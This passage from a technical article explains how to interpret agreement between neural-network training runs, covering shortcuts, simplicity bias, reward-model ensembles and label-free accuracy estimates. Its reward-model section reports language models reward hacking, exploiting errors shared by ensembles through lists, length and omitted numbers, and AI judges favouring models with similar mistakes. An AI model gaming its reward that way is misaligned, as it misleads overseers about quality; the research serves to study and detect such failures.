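The earlier explanation, that an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, accounts for much of this. The red and green lines gave different results, probably because the background textures contained unequal amounts of red and green. With 100 new agents and black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

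The explanation is incomplete, however. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected these agents to behave alike, but between a yellow line and a red gem they again split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. Some individual agents were also hard to account for:

- One agent trained on the yellow line preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.
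- One agent trained on the red line competently went for a blue line when the alternative was green.
- One of the 512 agents trained on a white line did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

The researchers found these outliers by searching many measurements of many agents, and some differences that turn up this way are noise. They dismissed one apparent oddity. An agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were between 45% and 50%.

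Competing goals don't always produce a very low kappa, because agents with different goals may still reach the same object first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimated that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time. An agent that wants the line and one that wants the gem would therefore both reach the line first in about 20% of mazes and the gem first in another 20%, so they would agree 40% of the time. If ten agents split five to five and those with the same goal always agree, raw agreement is

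(20 × 1 + 25 × 0.4) / 45 = 0.67

Kappa would then be 0.33 instead of −0.11, although the agents would be just as divided. The matrix would still show two blocks, with 100% agreement within each and 40% between them.

Comparing answers maze by maze could also explain why some agents show no preference. An agent that reaches each object first half the time may be indifferent, or it may consistently go to the nearer one. Two agents that go to the nearer object would agree in almost every maze.

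### Grammar models that split between two rules

The clearest splits come from small language models that learn to turn statements into questions, as in the study by Li and colleagues. The training questions again fit two rules, the main-clause rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary and is correct in English, and the first-verb rule, which moves the first auxiliary. On the unfamiliar test sentences, a model that always follows the main-clause rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the first-verb rule scores 0%.

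Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several datasets. Most of the models learned to copy plain statements as well as form questions. In some statements a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep". When the training data had no such statements, none of the 50 models learned the main-clause rule. When every copied statement had an interrupting clause, most models learned the rule, although the question examples were the same in both cases.

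Mixtures of the two kinds of statement produced disagreement between seeds. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences every 2,000 training steps and averaged the size of the changes. Every run with stable accuracy ended at either 100% or 0%, but this split was clear only after the researchers set aside the unstable runs, which kept swinging between the rules. An unstable run's final answers depend on when training stops as well as on the seed, so it is worth saving and comparing several late versions of each run.

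Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures in the copied statements. With fewer than five, the runs were stable but applied the main-clause rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on a general rule.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models from 80 random seeds at each of several sizes, on data in which 90% of the statements favoured the main-clause rule. Most models with six layers scored 100% on the unfamiliar sentences, and some scored 0%. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. The split among the larger models was statistically significant on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The researchers applied the test to the models'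 loss, a continuous measure of error, to make sure that the two peaks did not come from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

An average score can't show this difference. Suppose ten models average 70% and every wrong answer follows the first-verb rule. If seven models score 100% and three score 0%, raw agreement is 53%. If all ten independently give the right answer 70% of the time, it is 58%. These figures are close, but the answer matrices differ: in the first case each model is right on every item or wrong on every item, while in the second each model's errors are scattered across the items.

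Zhao and colleagues conclude that the three-layer models were too small to learn either rule. That is plausible, but a score near 70% could also come from an unlisted rule that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Checking whether the models treat equivalent sentences consistently would help decide between these explanations. With only ten runs, the dip test has little power, so the matrix and the comparison with candidate rules are more useful.

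### Failed and unfinished runs

A group of runs can agree with each other without sharing a rule. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and used a different seed for each to set new random weights in the last attention layer and output layer. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, the copies formed two groups. One scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The other scored close to 0% because its models hadn't learned to answer in the required format.

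If the researcher put all unusable answers in one category, the failed models would agree with each other on nearly every question. They would look like a group following its own rule, and only reading the outputs would reveal the real reason. More training data on the format solved the problem, and when exam questions made up over 20% of the training data, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

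Other runs need more time. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small networks to predict a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray trained the networks directly on the results for only seven of the eight possible three-cell patterns. The eighth result still had indirect effects, since a wrong value would cause errors at later steps, and a mathematical check confirmed that two steps of data were enough to determine it.

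After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing result. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first. A researcher who stopped at 50 passes would have seen disagreement between seeds and might have concluded that the data didn't determine the answer, when most runs hadn't found it yet.

Scores on the familiar patterns would have given some warning, because accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the familiar ones passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. This is another reason to compare only runs with similar in-distribution scores.

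More training doesn't always bring runs together. Juneja and colleagues followed models during training on a paraphrase task. Some models that relied on a shortcut but lay close to the boundary between groups drifted towards the better group, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Training a few runs for longer can therefore help explain low agreement. If the runs converge, they were probably unfinished, and if the groups move further apart, competing rules are more likely.

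### Borderline inputs and questions without a right answer

Runs can also disagree about an input because it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Of the 9,815 familiar MNLI examples, McCoy and colleagues found eight that exactly half of the 100 runs got right. In one, the premise mentions more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries at a gathering, and the hypothesis gives the number of judges and lawyers as 152. They suggest that the boundary is in roughly the same place for all the runs and that these eight examples lie near it.

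The runs' output probabilities can help to test whether low agreement comes from borderline inputs. If runs assign high probability to opposite answers, the input isn't borderline. Answers to borderline inputs still depend on the seed, but disagreement on them doesn't imply that the runs learned different rules.

Some inputs have no clear right answer. For example, "the judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but it may also suggest that the actor did not. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found the choice between "contradicts" and "neither" unclear for many HANS examples, so they merged the two labels. With three labels, runs that all reject the shortcut could still appear to disagree. A small panel of people can check for this problem. If they also disagree about an input, the cause may be an unclear question rather than the training.

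### What to do about each cause

| Finding | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Groups of runs match different rules | Decide which rule is right, then add training examples on which the rules differ |
| Runs are consistent but match no listed rule | Examine the inputs on which they differ and look for further rules |
| Runs give inconsistent answers to equivalent inputs | Try more varied training data or a larger model |
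| One run differs from all the others | Check its in-distribution score and train more seeds to see how common its behaviour is |
| More training makes the runs agree | Train every run for longer and repeat the test |
| People disagree about the answer too | Clarify the question, merge categories or allow "unclear" as an answer |

Adding examples that separate the rules has the best evidence. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled each original sentence as not implying the swapped one and added the pairs to the training data. Some of these labels were wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does imply "the seller met the buyer", but accuracy on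 MNLI stayed at 84%.

Accuracy on the swapped sentences in HANS was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training set, so the seed no longer made any difference there. Accuracy also improved on sentence types that the new examples didn't include. With 1,215 pairs, it rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases, but reached only 13% on passives. The models also became less accurate on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer.

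The form of the added examples mattered. Shuffling the words at random and assigning random labels did not help, and passive sentences helped much less than swapped ones. The examples can come from a different task, since Qin and colleagues changed how models formed questions by changing only the statements that the models copied. More data of the right kind does not guarantee agreement, however. Zhao and colleagues found that some runs still learned the first-verb rule even when all of the copied statements favoured the main-clause rule.

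A developer could instead train several runs and keep one that already follows the intended rule. This takes fewer resources than collecting data, but it works only if such a run exists, and none of Weber and colleagues' 50 networks handled all three kinds of unfamiliar input well. The developer would also need to confirm the choice on fresh inputs, given Le and Cao's warning about keeping the best seed.

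The effect of changing the model is less predictable. In the bracket puzzle, weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to check the nesting but three-layer networks more likely to count brackets.

Whichever remedy a developer tries, they should repeat the test with new seeds and include types of input that the added data doesn't cover. If Min and colleagues had tested only swapped sentences and not passives, the shortcut would have seemed to be gone.

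## Interpreting high agreement: sound generalisation or a shared mistake

Ten training runs can give the same wrong answer on every input. Suppose the task is to name the vehicle in a photograph, and each training image has a handwritten digit above the photograph, always 0 for a car and 1 for a truck. A network that uses only the digit scores 100% on images with the same pairing. If all ten runs do this, they will also agree on every new image, and their accuracy will depend only on how the tester pairs digits with vehicles.

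| Pairing in the test | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% | 1 |
| Random | 50% | 1 |
| Reversed | 0% | 1 |

If runs have a kappa of 1 but an accuracy of 50% on a task with two possible answers, they are all following the same wrong rule. Guessing would also give an accuracy of about 50%, but with a kappa near 0.

### Why every run can learn the same shortcut

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used these digit-and-vehicle images to study simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. They trained four standard image classifiers with different architectures, and all four relied only on the digit. Randomising the vehicles barely changed their outputs, but randomising the digits reduced their performance to chance. One of the architectures scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles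 alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

Shah and colleagues also made artificial datasets to define "simple" precisely. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, and a feature is simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. In one dataset, a single cut on the first number separates the classes. Along each of the other 49 numbers, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough for a perfect score.

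Networks of three different types used only the first of the 50 numbers. Randomising the other 49 left their performance perfect, but randomising the first reduced it to chance. Networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones were available. Without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, even after an extensive search over training settings.

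Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. Although training starts from random weights, the probability that the trained network relies on the simple feature approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. In that setting, nearly every seed leads to the same shortcut, so comparing seeds can't reveal it.

Much of the early evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial images, in which features are easy to define. In response, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a proof for XOR, where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even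 with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

Simplicity bias should make runs agree when one rule is much simpler than the others. When two rules are about equally simple, as rules based on the red and green channels may have been for the maze agents, small differences between seeds could determine which one each run learns.

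A shared shortcut also makes the runs' confidence misleading. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a false cue also bases its uncertainty on that cue, so it can be highly confident and wrong. Comparing the runs' probabilities instead of their answers may therefore not help.

### Shared labels in chest X-rays

Runs trained on the same data also share its labels, and those labels can mean something different elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on four collections of chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States and Spain, with more than 200,000 images in total. The earlier kappas of 0.75 to 0.86 measure agreement between three networks trained on the same collection with different seeds. Those values suggest the networks were fairly consistent, but their performance at other hospitals varied widely by condition. It was good for an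 enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs, and worst for "infiltration", a term for hazy patches in the lung.

Cohen and colleagues blame differences in labelling more than differences in the images. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. When people relabelled some of the images from one collection, the new labels often conflicted with the old ones, especially for pneumonia. Three radiologists who examined some of the same images did not all agree about one type of finding in 10% of them. The researchers suggest treating a network's output as, for example, "NIH pneumonia", after the institution that supplied the training data, instead of as pneumonia in general. Training more seeds on the same collection would only reproduce its labelling patterns.

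The earlier finding that networks trained on different collections can disagree despite performing well may partly reflect how performance and agreement are measured. Performance is how well a network ranks patients with a condition above those without it, whereas kappa uses yes/no decisions. Two networks can both rank patients well and still disagree about the borderline cases.

### Reward models that share a bias

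Reward models are an example where comparing seeds can catch some errors but not others. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people are expected to like them. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores, which is called reward hacking.

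Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models for three tasks: judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by pretraining T5, a Google language model, with five seeds and fine-tuning each pretrained copy with five seeds. On data like the training data, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was at most 1.2 percentage points.

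The reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of 16 new responses. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate each other's choices.

Averaging the scores of several reward models removed some of these errors. In one case, a single reward model gave a good score to an off-topic reply, and an ensemble could correct that score. For the largest reward models on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model. This win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining seed.

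But the ensembles could not correct errors that their members shared. After training against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the language models had changed in several ways:

- About half of the assistant's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Training against three of the five individual members had the same effect.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post.
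- Summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The first change was hard to predict from the training data, because people had preferred replies with lists as often as they had rejected them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses but make similar errors far from their training data, and training can push a language model into that region.

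Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, gave a mathematical explanation. The score that run i gives to a response can be written as

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ

Here r* is the correct score, b is the average error shared by all runs, and eᵢ is run i's own error. Averaging n runs shrinks the typical size of the individual errors in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a language model trained optimally on the average score approaches the performance it would have had if trained on r* + b. They did not test any ensembles.

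Their analysis also shows why a small shared error can matter. The standard training method includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original language model. At the optimum, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against an equally good response by e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 148 when λ is 0.2.

Researchers computing kappa for reward models should record which of two responses each run scores higher instead of comparing raw scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change their order, so runs can give different scores and still rank the responses the same way.

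### Similar mistakes in different language models

Models from different developers might make more independent mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by comparing different language models, not different seeds of one model.

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, and Fleiss' kappa doesn't remove this effect. In the earlier example with two equally common answers, runs that were independently right 90% of the time had a kappa of 0.64, although their mistakes coincided only by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two models and questions with K options, that term is

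Cₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, which are close to their accuracies if the models are well calibrated. The formula gives the agreement expected if the models made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options. Observed agreement, Cₒ, is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Then

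CAPA = (Cₒ − Cₑ) / (1 − Cₑ)

For the runs with a kappa of 0.64, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so CAPA is 0. If two models agree on 90% of questions with four options, CAPA is 0.46 when both are 90% accurate. It rises to 0.85 when both are 50% accurate, because they must be giving the same wrong answers to many questions.

CAPA requires the correct answers, so it can't replace kappa on unlabelled inputs. It is also undefined in the reversed digit example, because two models that are always wrong have to agree when there are only two options, which makes chance agreement 1. With four options, two models that always gave the same wrong answer would have a CAPA of 1.

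Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 language models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The result also doesn't show whether training runs of a single model with different seeds make more similar mistakes as the model improves.

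### What high agreement does establish

Runs can agree and all be wrong, but a high kappa is still strong evidence that an answer doesn't depend on the seed, which affects what to do next.

When runs agree, a researcher can study one in detail and expect the findings to apply to most of the others, whereas runs that disagree may each need their own investigation. If every run has learned the same shortcut, choosing another seed or averaging the runs probably won't remove it. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored the complex features in their datasets. The developer has to change something that the runs share, such as the training data.

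High agreement is weaker evidence of consistent behaviour when there are few runs, because a small set can miss behaviour that only a few seeds produce. Agreement indicates accuracy only if the share of runs that give an answer matches how often answers with that share are correct. This condition fails when the runs learn the same shortcut, since they can then agree on a wrong answer.

### Setting the cue against the intended rule

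The most direct check for a shared mistake is to build inputs on which the suspected cue and the intended rule lead to different answers. For the skin cancer classifier described earlier, a researcher could add ink marks to pictures of harmless moles and remove them from pictures of cancers. If the answers change with the ink, the runs have learned the shortcut. Kappa alone can't show this, so the inputs need correct labels. For example, nearly all the BERT runs agreed on passive sentences in HANS, and the error could be found only by comparing their answers with the labels.

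An easier check is to train a model on part of each input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. A small language model that saw both sentences scored 89.4%. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 61.6%, when guessing among the three equally common labels would score about 33.3%, so the second sentence contains cues to the label. This result doesn't show how much the model that saw both sentences relies on those cues, so that model still needs to be tested on examples where the cues point to the wrong answer.

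Both checks depend on someone suspecting the right cue. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates the search. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a rule that a computer can check on any text. Another model then edits texts to test whether a pattern affects the classifier's answers. This widens the search, but it can still miss a cue the first model doesn't propose. The edits can also change more than the intended pattern.

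Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found a way to identify exceptions to a cue without specifying the cue in advance. After training, Kumar applied the same small change to every training input. The model's answers flipped far more often on examples that went against the cue than on those that followed it, because the model uses one shared rule for the examples that follow the cue but fits each exception separately and less securely.

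Kumar tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The main measure is accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Giving the detected exceptions more weight in training raised this from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true combinations were known. But the method works only if the training data contains some exceptions, such as water birds against land.

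### Changing the architecture or the data

Varying the architecture as well as the seed can expose mistakes that depend on the architecture. It won't help if the same shortcut is the simplest rule for every architecture, as it was in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The three types of network they trained on artificial data were vulnerable to essentially the same small change in the inputs. Goel and colleagues found that including language models with Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not make mistakes more varied.

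New training data can expose cues and labelling habits that are specific to one source, as it did for the X-ray networks. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar benefit from changing the model used for evaluation. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on their preference data, detected more reward hacking in their trained language models than a large reward model trained on that data. But different datasets can contain the same cue. If doctors at every hospital draw ink marks around suspicious lesions, training on data from another hospital won't expose a network's reliance on those marks.

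Using another language model to mark the answers carries the same risk. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

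A researcher who changes the architecture or the data should train several seeds of each version and compute kappa within each version as well as across all of them. If runs agree within each version but not across versions, the seed is not the cause of the disagreement.

### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to search directly for a different rule that fits the training data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method called D-BAT. They train one model normally, then train a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs. With two possible answers, the penalty for agreeing on an input is

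−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the first model's probabilities for the two answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the second model's. If both models give the same answer a probability of 99%, the penalty is 3.9. If they are equally confident in opposite answers, it is only 0.02.

The D-BAT experiments used images in which a simple cue predicted every training label. In one set, each digit had its own colour. In the others, the cue was a digit shown with a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The test images had random colours or digits, so a model that followed the cue would score no better than chance. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two models.

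| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test source | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit with vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The 90.1% comes from an easier version with five digits instead of ten, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. The method worked less well on vehicles, especially when the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

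Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used a related method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train a single network with several output layers, called heads, and make the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs as statistically independent as possible. Maximising disagreement instead could produce two heads that always give opposite answers but use the same feature. Independence rules this out, because each head's answers would perfectly predict the other's. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the researcher keeps the head that does best on them.

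Lee and colleagues tried this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted every training label. On the worst combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained models scored 34.8%. Labelling a few inputs to choose the better model raised this only to 36.0%, so choosing between seeds hardly helped. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. But on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method tuned using group labels scored 81.1%.

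Both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that neither is always best, and that results change with how often the cue and the correct label conflict in those inputs. This is probably because the two penalties suit different rates of conflict. If the cue and the label always conflict, the cue rule and the intended rule disagree on every input, which suits D-BAT. If they conflict half the time, the two rules can be statistically independent, which suits DivDis. If they never conflict, the unlabelled inputs give no reason to separate the two rules.

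The second model can also disagree without learning a useful new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if unfamiliar inputs are easy to recognise, it may learn to tell them apart from the training data and change its answer only on them. Results with a perfect shortcut can vary between datasets too. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found that ensembles of three models disagreed confidently on virtually all test images for one dataset, but increasingly agreed late in training for another.

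A low kappa between these models can show that the training data allow another rule, even if ordinary training almost never finds it. It doesn't mean that an ordinary run's answer depends on its seed, because these models are trained to disagree. Deciding which rule is right still requires correct labels or knowledge of the task. Neither ordinary reruns nor training models to disagree can correct mistakes in the training labels, since every model has to fit them.

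## Estimating accuracy from agreement without labels

Agreement between runs may indicate how often the runs are wrong, though it can't show that any particular answer is right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that two runs differing only in their seed disagree about as often as each is wrong. If this were always true, a developer could estimate a network's error rate by training it twice and counting the disagreements on unlabelled inputs.

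Two runs' disagreement rate need not equal their error rate. If each run is wrong on 10% of inputs, they could disagree on anything from 0% (they make identical mistakes) to 20% (they never make mistakes on the same input). Jiang and Baek (2022), in a plain-language article about the work, point out that runs trained on the same examples might well make similar mistakes, which would keep disagreement below the error rate. The upper limit implies that the average error rate of two runs is at least half their disagreement rate on any set of inputs where each input has one correct answer.

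### How close the match is

Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). When two runs shared their training data but differed in initial weights or data order, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Disagreement also tracked small changes in error when the researchers varied network width, network depth or batch size. The match was similar for networks that were wrong on at least half of their inputs.

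The first two rows below come from their networks, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The other rows use figures given earlier for D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs and McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs.

| Runs | Test inputs | Disagreement | Average error | Error ÷ disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different initial weights | CIFAR-10 | 30.7% | 33.7% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, different data order | CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 33.5% | 1.1 |
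| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16% | 24% | 1.5 |
| BERT | MNLI | 7% | 16% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 51% | 74% | 1.5 |

Disagreement underestimates the error rate in every row. The gap is widest for BERT, perhaps because those runs shared their pretrained weights. All 100 BERT runs also got the same 5% of MNLI examples wrong, which adds to the error but not to the disagreement. Even on data from the training distribution, disagreement can be less than half the error rate.

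### Why calibrated votes make the two equal

Vote shares are calibrated if answers with a 90% vote share are right 90% of the time, answers with a 60% share are right 60% of the time, and so on. Jiang and colleagues proved that if vote shares are calibrated, expected disagreement equals expected error. To prove this for two possible answers, consider all the inputs on which answer A has vote share q.

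- **Disagreement:** the first run answers A and the second B with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. The total is 2q(1 − q).
- **Error:** because the votes are calibrated, A is right on a fraction q of these inputs, and a run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. B is right on the other 1 − q, and a run gets those wrong with probability q. The total is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

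The two are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal on average over all inputs.

With more than two possible answers, let qⱼ be the vote share of answer j on a given input. Two runs agree with probability Σⱼ qⱼ², and a run is right with probability equal to the vote share of the correct answer. If each answer is correct as often as its vote share implies, these two probabilities have the same average over inputs. The correct answer then behaves like the vote of one more run, so a run disagrees with it as often as with any other run.

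Disagreement between runs can equal error on average without equalling it on each input. Nakkiran and Bansal, who first reported the match for networks trained on separate datasets, found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less, and the two kinds roughly cancelled out. The two would be equal on every input if each input were either so easy that all runs got it right or so hard that they all guessed evenly among the answers.

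When vote shares are not perfectly calibrated, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the total calibration error. This limit is loose, since it was about 10 percentage points for the runs in the first row of the table, where the actual gap was 3. The proof covers the average over all possible pairs of runs, but a single pair is usually close to that average. Jiang and Baek call the reason for this an open problem.

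### When the match fails

Suppose that on every input, 90% of runs give one answer and 10% give the other. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the majority answer is right on 90% of inputs, the votes are calibrated and the average error is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Now suppose the inputs shift so that the majority is right on only 50% of them, while the votes still split 90 to 10. The error becomes

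0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50

Disagreement is still 0.18 because it depends only on the votes. In the extreme case, all the runs learn the same shortcut and never disagree, whatever their error rate.

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on shifted data using PACS, which contains photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A developer without labels could not have identified these exceptions.

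Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular. The proof supports the estimate only if the votes are calibrated on the new inputs, and checking this requires labels for those inputs. Anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Labelling 100 randomly chosen inputs is enough to estimate a run's error to within about 10 percentage points, without assuming calibration.

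They also tested whether it is safe to assume calibration. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets it also got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, which contribute most to the estimate.

Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity. After reading a draft of the criticism, they added to their final version the caveat that, without a prior reason to expect calibration, checking it requires labelled test data, which "would defeat the purpose" of the method. They maintain that calibration seems a fair assumption on familiar data.

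Kirsch and Gal's experiment also gives the method some support. As they included more disputed inputs, error rose almost linearly with disagreement and the gap between the two levelled off, even though calibration kept getting worse. Error can still equal disagreement when calibration is poor if overconfidence at some vote shares cancels underconfidence at others, but this is not guaranteed on a new dataset.

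*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels of AI judges that give numerical scores. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around the panel's average, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes five judges agree more closely but makes their average score less accurate. Disagreement falls from 0.8σ² to 0.08σ², while the error variance of the average rises from 0.2σ² to 0.92σ².

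### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement in a way that doesn't depend on calibration. It builds on accuracy-on-the-line, the earlier observation that if you plot many models' accuracy on familiar inputs against their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. Finding that line normally requires labels for the unfamiliar inputs. But Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually lies on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels.

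The points fit a line better after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This converts a fraction into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The two relations are

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

with approximately the same a and b in both. The simplest version of the method, ALine-S, has four steps:

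1. Calculate the agreement of every pair of models on both sets of inputs, and transform the values.
2. Fit a straight line through the points, which gives a and b.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Put each model's familiar accuracy into the first equation to estimate its unfamiliar accuracy.

For example, CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set whose makers tried to follow CIFAR-10's collection process. Its agreement line has slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a transformed accuracy of 1.28, so its estimated transformed accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which converts back to 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

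A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the unfamiliar inputs. It needs at least three models and is usually a little more accurate. The table compares it with treating raw agreement as accuracy.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Average miss, ALine-D | Average miss, raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
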